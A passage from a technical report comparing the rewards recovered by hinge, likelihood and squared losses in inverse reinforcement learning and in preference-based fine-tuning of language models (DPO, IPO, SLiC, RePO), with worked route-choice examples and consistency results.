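Training adjusts only f. When the learner matches the expert, D must again be ½, but this now requires f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s), which varies between actions. For routes A, B and C, f is −0.36, −2.30 and −1.61. Subtracting C's value gives 1.25 for A and −0.69 for B, the same as the weights from the likelihood loss.

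In AIRL, the learner's reward, log D − log(1 − D), simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s), so the learner maximises its return under f plus its policy's entropy. Gleave and Toyer show that in an undiscounted task with deterministic transitions, the discriminator's gradient is half the maximum entropy likelihood gradient if f equals the soft advantage Q − V of the current reward and the learner is already soft optimal for that reward. Neither condition is guaranteed to hold during training, so they offer the result as intuition for why AIRL succeeds, not as a proof that it converges.

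A reward equal to log π_E reproduces the expert in the original environment, but it contains the expert's long-run values, which depend on the dynamics. AIRL tries to separate the two by giving f a fixed form,

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g is meant to learn the reward and h the potential. Gleave and Toyer prove that at the global optimum g equals the true reward up to a constant, and h the soft value up to a constant, if three conditions hold:

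- The true reward depends only on the state.
- Every action has a certain outcome.
- The environment is decomposable.

Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them, or if a chain of such links connects them. An environment is decomposable if every pair of its states is linked. A grid on which each move goes to a neighbouring square is not decomposable. If we colour it like a chessboard, each square leads only to squares of the other colour, so white squares are never linked to black ones. In our own example with γ = 0.9, we could subtract 1 from the reward of every white square and add 0.9 to every black one. The gain of 0.9 on each black square would cancel the discounted loss of 0.9 × 1 on the next white one. The total discounted reward of every path from a given square would therefore change by the same amount, and the expert's behaviour would not change. Letting the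 expert stay put links the two colours, because a white square can then lead to itself or to a black neighbour.

The theorem is narrow. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard benchmarks such as the Atari games are decomposable, and AIRL may not reach the global optimum. With random transitions, there may also be no function of the two states that equals the expert's advantage.

Another response is to keep the divergence but have training adjust the reward directly. f-IRL does this with f-divergences, a family of measures, including the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences, that compare two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities. It looks for a reward whose policy visits states with frequencies close to the expert's. When the frequencies match, the divergence is zero but the reward need not be, because the reward generates the matching behaviour. Zeng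 and colleagues note that the published version of the method has no proof of convergence and that the method handles only rewards that depend on the state. They regard such rewards as better suited to transfer because they are less sensitive to changes in the dynamics.

Every divergence in the family is zero at a reward that reproduces the expert exactly. When no candidate reward does so, the choice of divergence affects the answer, particularly for rare behaviour. Suppose an expert takes a strange route on 1 per cent of trips, and the model gives it a probability of one in a million. The route adds 0.09 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the model's probability falls to one in a trillion, the route adds 0.23, and the amount grows without limit as the probability shrinks. The route adds only about 0.0035 to the Jensen–Shannon divergence in both cases. A likelihood loss therefore changes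 the reward to make the strange route more probable, which is appropriate if the route reflects a real preference but not if it was a recording error.

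## What each loss recovers when the expert's choices vary

Few experts make the same choice every time. A likelihood loss models this variation, while a hinge loss only allows for it through slack variables. The two can therefore recover very different rewards from the same records.

An expert whose choices vary may still be choosing optimally. Rawat and Rust point out that an optimal decision maker in a Markov decision process generally has no reason to randomise, because a single action is almost always best in each state. Economists reconcile this with varied data by assuming that the analyst sees only part of what the decision maker sees. For example, a driver who listens to traffic reports may take the best route every day and still look inconsistent to an analyst who has only the trip records.

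### Consistency

Suppose a driver makes the same trip every morning and takes option y with probability q_y. The reward gives each option a score v_y, which the analyst can set freely. Let L(z, y) be the target loss from predicting z when the driver takes y, and S(v, y) the surrogate loss of the scores v on the same trip. Averaging over the driver's choices gives two conditional risks, "conditional" because the situation is fixed:

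target risk of predicting z = Σ q_y L(z, y)

surrogate risk of the scores v = Σ q_y S(v, y)

*On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* (Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach, 2022) defines a surrogate as consistent with L if, for every q, any scores that minimise the surrogate risk give the highest score to an option that minimises the target risk. The definition can treat each situation separately because, with unlimited data and a reward flexible enough to set the scores independently in every situation, minimising the overall average risk means minimising each conditional risk.

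If L is the 0–1 loss, which counts every wrong prediction as 1, the target risk of predicting z is 1 − q_z, so a consistent surrogate must give the most frequent option the highest score. The hinge loss does this when there are two options. If the driver takes A on 60 per cent of trips and A outscores B by m, the surrogate risk is 0.6 max(0, 1 − m) + 0.4 max(0, 1 + m), which is lowest at m = 1. The minimiser is 1 for any share of A between a half and 1, and −1 for any share between 0 and a half.

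### Why an upper bound is not enough

With more than two options and a free score for each, the hinge loss of maximum margin planning becomes the max-margin loss,

S(v, y) = max over z of [L(z, y) + v_z] − v_y.

Like the other hinge losses, it is an upper bound on its target loss. According to Nowak-Vila and colleagues, the bound is usually far from tight, so lowering it does not necessarily lower the target loss.

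In this report's example, a driver takes route A on 45 per cent of trips, B on 35 per cent and C on 20 per cent. The target is the 0–1 loss. The table compares a flat reward with one that favours A.

| Scores for A, B, C | Loss if the driver takes A | B | C | Surrogate risk | Wrong-choice error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 to 0.80, depending on how ties break |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.55 |

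The bound holds in both rows, but it is lower in the row with the worse choice. Favouring A reduces the loss by 1 on the 45 per cent of trips that use A and increases it by 1 on the other 55 per cent.

No other scores do better than the flat ones. Let g be the gap between the highest score and the runner-up, and q₁ the probability of the highest-scoring option. The loss is at least 1 − g when the driver takes that option and at least 1 + g when the driver takes any other, so the surrogate risk is at least

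q₁(1 − g) + (1 − q₁)(1 + g) = 1 + (1 − 2q₁)g.

If no option has a probability of a half or more, 1 − 2q₁ is positive and any gap raises the risk. Lowering the third route's score while the first two stay equal also raises the risk, because the driver sometimes takes the third route. Therefore only a flat reward, which gives every route the same score, minimises the risk. The margin excluded the zero reward when the expert was consistent, but here the zero reward is a minimiser.

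Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that maximum margin planning has serious drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. They argued that this happens often, either because the expert is imperfect or because the planner's states leave out something that matters to the expert. The 45/35/20 driver is a small example of this problem.

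### When one option is dominant

If A's probability, q₁, is above a half, 1 − 2q₁ is negative, so widening the score gap in A's favour lowers the risk until the gap reaches 1. For a driver who takes A, B and C on 60, 30 and 10 per cent of trips, the max-margin loss gives scores of (1, 0, 0) and a surrogate risk of 0.8.

Liu proved in 2007 that, for the 0–1 loss, the max-margin loss is consistent if and only if some option has a probability above a half in every situation (as reported by Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi, 2020, in *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks*). The 2022 paper extends the "if" direction to any target loss that is a distance, meaning that it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, when one option has a probability of at least a half. For the 0–1 loss, the guarantee is weak at exactly a half, because the flat scores tie with (1, 0, 0).

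The recovered reward therefore jumps at the threshold. The max-margin loss gives a flat reward if the driver takes A on 49 of 100 trips, but gives (1, 0, 0) whether the driver takes A on 51 trips or 90.

Dominance is harder to achieve over a sequence of steps. An expert who takes the usual action with probability 0.9 at every step follows the usual path for seven steps with probability 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, so no path is dominant. A margin that treats all other paths as equally wrong then fails. A margin that counts the steps on which two paths differ can do better. If every step has its own free scores and no choice restricts later ones, the loss splits into a separate max-margin loss for each step, and the usual action is dominant at each step with 90 per cent. But if a step offers three actions at 45, 35 and 20 per cent, the loss fails at that step too. In *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for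 General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer*, Chen, Monfort and colleagues note more generally that maximum margin planning is inconsistent even for the number of mismatched states, because a one-step task is a case of Liu's result.

### What the other losses recover

The table gives the minimisers of several losses for both drivers, calculated for this report, with the lowest score in each set to zero. The squared loss compares each route's score with 1 if the driver took that route and 0 otherwise, so its minimiser is the list of shares. The suboptimality loss has no margin and is lowest at the flat reward whenever choices vary. To exclude that reward, the gap between the highest and lowest scores is fixed at 1 for this loss.

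| Loss | 45/35/20 | 60/30/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Suboptimality, size fixed | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Max-margin | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Squared | (0.25, 0.15, 0) | (0.50, 0.20, 0) |
| Likelihood, temperature 1 | (0.81, 0.56, 0) | (1.79, 1.10, 0) |

When the reward's size is fixed, the reward that minimises the suboptimality loss gives A and B the same score, even for a driver who takes A twice as often. Raising B's score to match A's does not increase the loss on trips that use A, since A is still optimal, and it reduces the loss on trips that use B.

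The max-margin loss ranks the right route first for the 60/30/10 driver but gives B and C the same score, although the driver takes B three times as often. Its scores therefore can't help decide where to send this driver if A closes. The likelihood loss scores B above C by log 3 ≈ 1.10. Both the likelihood loss and the squared loss rank the routes by frequency for any q, so both are consistent with the 0–1 loss. Whether frequency reflects preference depends on the expert model. If the driver takes C only when A and B are flooded, a low share for C does mean that C is usually worse, but the share also depends on how often A and B flood.

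Ziebart and colleagues compared margin and likelihood methods using GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxis over 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each path. They trained each method on a fifth of the usable trips and tested how well it predicted the routes of the remaining 7,403 from their start and destination.

| Model | Average share of route matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
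|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax over actions | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The margin method predicted drivers' routes better than assuming they took the fastest one, so its reward was far from flat. It shares one set of weights across thousands of trips, many of which presumably have one obvious route. Both likelihood methods still did better, as the theory would suggest, but the comparison does not isolate consistency as the cause. For example, Ziebart and colleagues fitted the maximum entropy model to a reduced set of reasonably good paths. The test also measures prediction, not whether the weights match the drivers' preferences.

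The two likelihood models also differ because the softmax model divides probability at each junction, not among whole paths. If three paths are equally good but two of them share their first road, the model gives the separate path 50 per cent and the others 25 per cent each. The most probable path under this model therefore does not always have the highest reward.

### Target losses that count some mistakes as worse

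With other target losses, the max-margin loss can be consistent whatever the probabilities. Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove in the 2022 paper that, with more than two options, consistency requires L to be a distance with a particular structure. For any three options there must be an option z, possibly one of the three, that lies between each pair:

L(y₁, y₂) = L(y₁, z) + L(z, y₂), and likewise for the pairs y₁, y₃ and y₂, y₃.

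The 0–1 loss fails this test. If z is A, then B and C would have to be 1 + 1 = 2 apart, but they are 1 apart. Squared distance fails because it is not a metric. The share of mismatched positions in a permutation, a common loss for matching problems, also fails.

Distances on a tree meet the three-way condition. In a tree, such as a road network without loops, the routes between any three places meet at a junction, which serves as z. The simplest case is a set of points along a line. Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove that the max-margin loss is consistent for all such distances. They leave open whether the three-way condition is sufficient in general, although they give one example of a consistent loss that meets it and is not a distance on a tree.

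In an example worked out for this report, three car parks are at 0, 1 and 2 kilometres along a street, and a driver uses them on 40, 25 and 35 per cent of days. The target loss is the distance between the predicted car park and the one the driver uses. The middle car park has the lowest target risk, at 0.75 km, against 0.95 km for the first and 1.05 km for the last. Minimising the max-margin loss gives scores of (0, 1, 0), which correctly ranks the middle car park highest. Minimising the likelihood loss gives (0.47, 0, 0.34), which ranks the first car park highest and the middle one lowest.

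An analyst who uses the likelihood loss can correct this afterwards by computing each car park's expected distance from the fitted probabilities. Likelihood methods need this step, according to the 2020 paper, because the target loss plays no part in the fitting. The max-margin scores are more misleading when read as preferences, because they rate the driver's least-used car park highest for being the safest guess. The max-margin loss is consistent with its imitation target here, but the reward it recovers misrepresents the driver.

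### Repairing the margin

Two modified losses keep much of the max-margin form. Both start from the fact that the strongest single rival is also the worst lottery over options, so that

S(v, y) = max over lotteries p of Σ p_z [L(z, y) + v_z] − v_y.

The restricted max-margin loss, introduced in the 2022 paper, allows only lotteries for which y, the option the driver took, is a best prediction. For the 0–1 loss, this means no option can be more likely than y. Under flat scores, the worst such lottery over three routes is an even split, so the loss is 2/3 on every trip. Under (1, 0, 0), the loss is 0 when the driver takes A and 1 otherwise. For the 45/35/20 driver, the risk is therefore 0.55 under (1, 0, 0) and 0.67 under flat scores, and minimizing it ranks A first.

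The restricted loss is guaranteed to be consistent if every best prediction is an option with positive probability. The 0–1 loss meets this condition because its best prediction is the most likely of the K options, which has a probability of at least 1/K. Squared distance does not meet it. If the driver splits evenly between the car parks at 0 and 2 km, the middle one minimises the expected squared distance even though the driver never uses it. Nowak-Vila and colleagues show that the restricted loss is inconsistent for squared distance. They leave open whether the restricted maximisation is tractable when the options are sequences or permutations.

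The max-min-margin loss goes further. It replaces the loss of predicting y with the loss of the best prediction against the lottery:

S(v, y) = max over p of { min over z of Σ p_x L(z, x) + Σ p_x v_x } − v_y.

It is consistent with every target loss, but each update now contains a maximum over lotteries with a minimum inside it. The 2020 paper solves this max-min problem with repeated projection steps, each of which takes no more computation than finding the strongest rival.

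Neither repaired loss is an upper bound on the target. Under the scores (0.1, 0, 0), the prediction is wrong if the driver takes B, so the 0–1 loss is 1, but both repaired losses are 0.70. Being an upper bound is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for consistency.

The max-min-margin loss also has a guarantee for scores that only nearly minimise it. If L is symmetric and a best prediction always has a probability of at least 1/C, the excess target risk is at most C times the excess surrogate risk. With three routes and the 0–1 loss, C is 3, so an excess surrogate risk of 0.01 raises the probability of a wrong choice by at most 0.03 above the minimum. The known bounds for likelihood and squared losses grow with the square root of the excess surrogate risk, so the same 0.01 allows an excess target risk of the order of 0.1.

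The two repaired losses give scores of (1, 0, 0) for both drivers, so at 60/30/10 they separate B from C no better than the original max-margin loss does. Nowak-Vila and colleagues' formula for the minimisers of the max-min-margin loss explains why. If every option has positive probability and one prediction is strictly best, each option's score is, up to a constant, minus the target loss of making that prediction when the expert takes that option. The driver's shares therefore determine only which option is best, and the scores below the top come from the analyst's target loss.

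### Adversarial inverse optimal control

Chen and colleagues extend the same idea to sequences. In their game, a learner chooses a policy to minimise the target loss, and an adversary chooses an imagined demonstrator's policy to maximise it, subject to matching the real demonstrator's feature expectations. The reward weights w are the Lagrange multipliers on the matching constraints, as in the maximum entropy problem. When there is only a single choice and each option has its own unconstrained score, the game reduces to the max-min-margin loss.

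The learner can also have different dynamics from the demonstrator, as when a slow robot imitates a fast one. The inferred reward explains the demonstrations, and the learner's policy separately minimises the imitation loss.

Chen and colleagues prove consistency for any target loss that adds up over states, provided that the features are rich enough that only the true policy matches them. In an example worked for this report, the only feature records whether the 45/35/20 driver took B, the tunnel. The adversary must take B on 35 per cent of trips but can split the other 65 per cent between A and C in any way. A learner that always predicts B is right 35 per cent of the time. Dividing its predictions evenly between A and C guarantees only 32.5 per cent, and always predicting A may never be right. The learner therefore chooses B, although A would be right 45 per cent of the time. Adding a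 feature for A, the main road, fixes all three shares, and the learner then chooses A.

The method gives a useful bound even with poor features. If the true policy satisfies the constraints, the learner's expected loss is at most the value of the game, because that value is the expected loss against the worst policy that satisfies them. In the tunnel example, the value and the learner's expected loss are both 0.65.

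This method takes more computation than a margin method. A table of payoffs for every pair of deterministic policies would be exponentially large, so Chen and colleagues use the double oracle method, which solves the game for a short list of policies, adds each player's best reply to the list, and repeats until neither player can improve. Finding a best reply is an ordinary planning problem, so each update of w requires running a planner many times.

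Tests of the adversarial method used simulated robots crossing a grid, usually 9 by 9 squares with moves that succeeded 70 per cent of the time. The robots' costs depended on seven features plus random noise the features did not capture. The adversarial method stayed closer to the demonstrator, on average, than maximum margin planning did across the noise levels, grid sizes and amounts of data tested. It also did better when the learner's moves were less reliable than the demonstrator's or when obstacles blocked only the learner.

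In another test, Chen and colleagues had the methods imitate a human camera operator following high school basketball games, training on 23 recordings and testing on 23 others. Maximum margin planning did so badly that they left it off the plots of average error. The adversarial method had smaller errors than linear regression. Both tests measure imitation, which the adversarial method optimises, and neither compares the recovered weights with the true ones.

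### The case for the hinge loss

The results so far assume that the analyst can choose scores freely in each situation. If the analyst must use a restricted class of rules, the comparison can turn in favour of the hinge loss. *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov, 2021) studies yes-or-no predictions under restrictions imposed for reasons such as fairness or ease of explanation. Earlier consistency theorems assume that the class contains a rule as good as the best unrestricted one (correct specification). Kitagawa and colleagues drop this assumption and ask whether a surrogate still leads to the best rule in the class.

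A restricted rule must trade off errors in some situations against errors in others, so the surrogate has to weight them correctly. Let η be the probability of "yes" in a situation. Predicting "yes" there instead of "no" raises the error by 1 − 2η. Suppose the scores can take any value between −1 and 1 as long as their signs follow a permitted rule. For the hinge loss, the best surrogate risk for "yes" minus the best for "no" is also 1 − 2η. For the squared loss, this difference has the same sign but size (1 − 2η)², which shrinks small differences much more than large ones.

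Suppose a driver takes the main road on 65 per cent of weekday trips and 5 per cent of weekend trips, and a side street otherwise. Weekdays account for 80 per cent of trips. The analyst must recommend the same route for every day. Always predicting the main road is wrong on 47 per cent of trips, and always predicting the side street is wrong on 53 per cent.

| | Weekdays | Weekends | Weighted total | Recommendation |
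|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 or hinge | −0.30 | 0.90 | −0.06 | main road |
| Squared | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.09 | side street |

The entries show how much the main road adds to the risk compared with the side street. The likelihood loss also leads to the side street here because it gives too much weight to weekends, when the driver is most predictable.

Kitagawa and colleagues prove that a surrogate ranks all rules in the same order as the 0–1 loss, for every distribution of the data, if and only if the surrogate's difference is a positive multiple of 1 − 2η. Among the common losses they examine, only the hinge has this property. The result extends to errors that differ in severity, measured for example in minutes lost.

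The theorem covers choices between two options, such as quitting or continuing. With three or more options, the max-margin loss can fail even when the scores are unrestricted, as it does for the driver whose choices split 45/35/20.

Even with two options, most IRL methods restrict the scores, not only their signs. Kitagawa and colleagues give two conditions under which the hinge loss still finds the best permitted rule. First, predicting "yes" wherever a permitted score function exceeds a threshold must always give a permitted rule. Second, for every permitted rule, the function that equals 1 where the rule predicts "yes" and −1 elsewhere must be a permitted score function. A reward that is linear in features generally fails the second condition, because a linear function cannot jump between two levels.

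The failure can reverse the sign of a weight. In another example, the main road's score is w times the minutes it saves. On 90 per cent of days it saves 1 minute, and the driver takes it 70 per cent of the time. On the other 10 per cent it saves 10 minutes, but the driver takes it 20 per cent of the time, perhaps because of a toll that the records omit. Any positive w predicts the main road every day and is wrong on 35 per cent of trips, compared with 65 per cent for any negative w. Yet the hinge loss is lowest at w = −0.1, which implies that the driver dislikes saving time. This happens because the score is ten times as large on the rare days, so they outweigh the common ones. The likelihood loss also gives a negative weight.

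Both conditions hold if the analyst allows every score between −1 and 1 that does not fall as the minutes saved increase. Minimising the hinge loss then gives a score of 1 on both kinds of day, so the model always predicts the main road. Kitagawa and colleagues show that such scores can be fitted by linear programming, so the problem stays tractable.

This guarantee holds only for an exact minimiser of the hinge risk. In a counterexample adapted from Kitagawa and colleagues, the two kinds of day are equally common, and the driver always takes the main road when it saves 1 minute and never when it saves 10. The scores still can't fall as the saving grows, so the best permitted rule is wrong on half of all trips. Scores of zero on both kinds of day give the lowest hinge risk, 1. Scores of −0.01 on the 1-minute days and 0.01 on the 10-minute days raise the risk only to 1.01, but they predict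 wrongly on every trip.

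## Rewards from pairwise preferences

Pairwise preferences are now a common source of rewards for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model trained on these choices learns to score responses. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores.

On a single pair, the hinge, logistic and squared losses all give the majority's choice the higher reward. They differ in the size of the gap between the two rewards, and in the reward function they recover when it has to fit many overlapping comparisons.

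### The Bradley-Terry loss

The Bradley-Terry model sets the log-odds of preferring y₁ to y₂ equal to the difference in their rewards:

Pr[y₁ preferred to y₂] = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

A reward model is usually trained to minimise the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the comparisons. If y_w was preferred to y_l, the loss for that comparison is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m = r(y_w) − r(y_l). This is the logistic loss, and it equals the likelihood loss for a softmax expert with two options and a temperature of 1.

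*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives assumptions that lead to the Bradley-Terry model. Each option has a fixed true reward. Each rater adds a personal bias to each reward and picks the option with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases has a standard logistic distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. If the difference is Gaussian, the result is an older model by Thurstone (1927).

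The loss therefore turns disagreement among raters into a difference between rewards. If 75 per cent of raters prefer the first option, its reward is higher by log 3 ≈ 1.10 under the logistic assumption and by 0.67 standard deviations under the Gaussian one. A bias that all raters share, such as a liking for long answers, becomes part of the recovered reward.

Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained with this loss recovers the differences between true rewards as comparisons accumulate. The proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct and that the true reward is a smooth function of the text's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The estimates are least reliable where raters almost all agree. A rise in agreement from 99 to 99.5 per cent increases the implied reward gap from 4.60 to 5.29, while a rise from 55 to 55.5 per cent increases it by only 0.02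 (calculated here). Sun and colleagues therefore suggest comparing options that are fairly close in reward.

### Policies that act as their own reward

RLHF usually penalises the trained policy π for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the language model as it was before this stage:

maximise E[r(y)] − β KL(π, π_ref)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the responses that π produces, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

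π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is a softmax policy with temperature β, tilted towards responses that the reference policy already favoured. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Since Z is the same for every response to a prompt, it cancels when we subtract one reward from another:

r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β [log(π*(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π*(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))]

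Direct methods compute the right-hand side for the policy being trained and use it as the score m in a loss. They fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning, and the log-ratio β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) acts as the reward. For example, if training triples the probability of the preferred response and leaves the other response's probability unchanged, the reward gap between them is β log 3.

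*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) shows that three well-known direct methods differ only in the loss function they apply to this score.

| Method | Curve | Loss at score m |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | logistic | log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) |
| Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) | hinge | max(0, 1 − m) |
| Identity preference optimisation (IPO) | squared | (1 − m)² |

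This comparison leaves out a term in the original SLiC that directly raises the probability of good responses. Other convex functions that slope downward at zero, such as the exponential loss e⁻ᵐ, give new losses in the family.

Tang and colleagues prove that the global minimiser of a direct loss is the policy that RLHF would reach with a reward model fitted using the same curve. The reward each loss recovers therefore matters as much for direct methods as for reward models.

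The equivalence may fail before training reaches the global minimum. A direct method penalises the policy's movement only on responses in the dataset, while the KL penalty covers the responses the policy produces. In Tang and colleagues' example using mixtures of Gaussians, the penalty on dataset responses had several local minima, some far from the reference policy. When they trained a model to summarise text, this penalty and the KL penalty moved together at large values of β but diverged at small ones.

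### Reward gaps under a KL penalty

Suppose a share q of raters prefers the first of two options and the reward can take any value. Let the gap be the first option's reward minus the second's. The logistic loss is lowest when the gap is log(q/(1 − q)), the squared loss when it is 2q − 1, and, for any q between 1/2 and 1, the hinge loss when it is 1. The table lists these gaps, which were calculated for this report.

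| Loss | 55% prefer the first | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.20 | 1.10 | 2.94 |
| Hinge, margin 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The KL-penalised policy depends on the exponential of the reward, so the size of the reward gap determines how often it produces each option. The next table, also calculated for this report, gives the first option's share if the reference policy produces both equally often.

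| Loss | β | 55% prefer the first | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 55% | 75% | 95% |
| Hinge | 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Squared | 1 | 52% | 62% | 71% |
| Logistic | 0.25 | 69% | 98.8% | over 99.9% |
| Hinge | 0.25 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Squared | 0.25 | 60% | 88% | 97% |

At β = 1, a policy trained on the logistic reward chooses each option as often as raters prefer it. The hinge loss produces the same policy whether a slim majority or nearly all raters prefer an option. At β = 0.25, a policy trained on the hinge reward chooses the majority's option 98 per cent of the time, even if 45 per cent of raters prefer the other.

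Changing β can make two losses give the same reward gap for one pair, but not for all pairs at once. Under the logistic loss, the gap when one option is preferred 95 per cent of the time is about 15 times the gap when it is preferred 55 per cent of the time. The ratio is 9 under the squared loss and 1 under the hinge loss.

Near the reference policy, however, a single adjustment to β works well. Tang and colleagues approximate each smooth loss f around a score of zero and find that β times the ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)| determines the strength of regularisation. The ratio is ½ for the logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss. DPO therefore starts out like IPO with half the β, which is why the gap in the 55 per cent column is twice as large for the logistic loss as for the squared loss.

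If every rater prefers the first option, the logistic loss keeps falling as the gap between the two options' rewards grows. DPO then pushes the policy towards always giving that option, whatever the value of β, whereas the IPO and SLiC losses stop falling at a finite gap. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Azar and colleagues, who developed IPO, in which every comparison agrees with a fixed ranking of three responses.

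With β tuned separately for each, the losses performed about equally well in a summarisation experiment by Tang and colleagues, who used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as a stand-in for true preferences. For every loss, performance rose to a similar peak and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. The squared loss peaked at a β of about 1 and most other losses at about 10. The experiment did not measure the recovered rewards, which could differ even though average quality was similar.

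### Three options on one scale

A reward has to place every option on a single scale, and the losses lead to different placements even when they rank each pair the same way. In a worked example, responses A, B and C have true Bradley-Terry rewards of log 2.25, log 1.5 and 0 (about 0.81, 0.41 and 0), so raters prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, B to C 60 per cent, and A to C 69 per cent. Each pair appears equally often.

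At the true rewards, the predicted probabilities match the observed shares on all three pairs, so the logistic loss is at its minimum on each pair. Minimizing the loss therefore recovers the rewards up to a constant.

The hinge loss determines the gap between the rewards of A and C, but not where B falls between them. Widening the gap up to 1 lowers both the loss on A against C and the combined loss on the other two pairs. Beyond 1, each extra unit adds 0.31 to the loss on A against C, because 31 per cent of raters prefer C, and lowers the combined loss on the other pairs by only 0.20. The total loss is therefore lowest at a gap of exactly 1. Moving B closer to A raises the loss on B against C or A against B by as much as it lowers the loss on the other, so the rewards (1, 0, 0), (1, 0.4, 0) and (1, 1, 0) all have an average hinge loss of 0.805.

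A regulariser determines B's reward. A small penalty on the sum of squared rewards sets it halfway between the rewards of A and C. If the analyst first fixes C's reward at zero, the same penalty makes B's reward zero too. At β = 1, with a uniform reference policy, B's share of responses is 32 per cent under the logistic reward and anywhere from 21 to 42 per cent under the hinge rewards.

Small changes in the data have a similar effect. If the majorities on the two steps are 61 and 59 per cent instead of 60 and 60, the hinge loss gives B the same reward as C. If they are 59 and 61, it gives B the same reward as A.

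The squared loss gives rewards of (0.39, 0.19, 0), which are in the right order but about half their true size. Tang and colleagues point out that this loss recovers each response's average win rate against the responses in the dataset, up to a constant. With the target gap of 1 used here, the win rate is multiplied by two. The squared-loss rewards therefore depend on which alternatives the analyst collected, while the logistic rewards don't if the Bradley-Terry model is correct.

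### A hinge without a reference model

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, simplify the hinge method further. Their score M is the preferred response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected response's. A token is a word or part of a word, and averaging stops long responses from scoring lower merely because they contain more tokens. The loss is

max(0, γ − M),

where the target margin γ lies between 0 and 1 and is the only setting specific to the loss. Once a pair exceeds the margin, it no longer affects training. In one run this applied to 48 per cent of pairs after 200 steps and 58 per cent after 400.

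RePO is a limiting case of SimPO, a method by Meng and colleagues (2024) that applies the logistic curve to β(M − γ). As β grows, SimPO's weight on a pair approaches 1 when M is below the margin γ and 0 when M is above it. Similarly, as the temperature falls, a softmax expert's likelihood loss turns into the suboptimality loss.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the hinge has the same minimisers as the 0–1 loss. They prove that, with a margin of zero, the hinge is a multiple of the highest convex curve that never exceeds the 0–1 loss. On a single comparison, both losses are lowest at any score of zero or more. The argument does not extend to averages over conflicting comparisons, where the zero-margin hinge, like the suboptimality loss, is lowest at a tie. RePO's positive margin makes it rank the majority's choice first, but the proof covers only the zero-margin hinge.

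The table compares the curves by their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the responses.

| Method | Curve | Llama3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC | hinge | 26.9% | 24.1% | 65.1% |
| IPO | squared | 35.9% | 22.3% | 62.6% |
| DPO | logistic | 40.2% | 20.3% | 70.4% |
| SimPO | logistic with margin | 43.8% | 30.2% | 72.4% |
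| RePO | hinge | 46.7% | 30.4% | 73.6% |

RePO did best on all three models. SLiC, which also uses a hinge, did much worse, while SimPO, which scores responses the same way as RePO but uses a different curve, came close. How a method scores responses seems to matter more here than the curve. Wu and colleagues tested the curve more directly by replacing DPO's logistic curve with RePO's hinge while still scoring responses as DPO does. This raised the win rate on Gemma2 from 70.4 to 73.8 per cent, but the hinge version also had a margin to tune, so the gain may not come from the curve alone.

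### Guarantees for restricted models

Like Kitagawa and colleagues, Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ask what a surrogate guarantees when the analyst must use a restricted class of models, such as neural networks. They look for a bound of the form

excess ranking error ≤ Γ(excess surrogate loss),

which has to hold for every model in the class and every distribution of comparisons. "Excess" means the amount by which the model does worse on each pair than the class's best model for that pair, averaged over pairs. A useful Γ is close to zero when the excess surrogate loss is.

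Their main negative theorem makes three assumptions about the class:

- For any single pair, some model ranks it correctly.
- The class contains the zero reward.
- However small ε is, there are two different responses to which every model gives scores less than ε apart.

Mohri and Zhong call the last property equicontinuity, although it is weaker than the standard property of that name. They expect it to hold for neural networks, whose scores change little between near-synonyms. By the theorem, Γ must be at least 1 everywhere, so the bound does not restrict the error rate, which can never exceed 1.

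The proof needs only one pair. Write Φ(m) for the surrogate loss at score m.

1. Choose a pair that no model can separate by ε, and suppose that every rater prefers the second response.
2. The zero reward ties the two responses. Mohri and Zhong count this tie as an error, so its ranking error is 1, while some other model in the class has an error of 0.
3. The zero reward has a surrogate loss of Φ(0), and no model gets below Φ(ε). Its excess surrogate loss is therefore at most Φ(0) − Φ(ε).
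4. The bound now requires Γ(Φ(0) − Φ(ε)) ≥ 1. As ε shrinks, the quantity in brackets goes to zero, so Γ cannot be small there.

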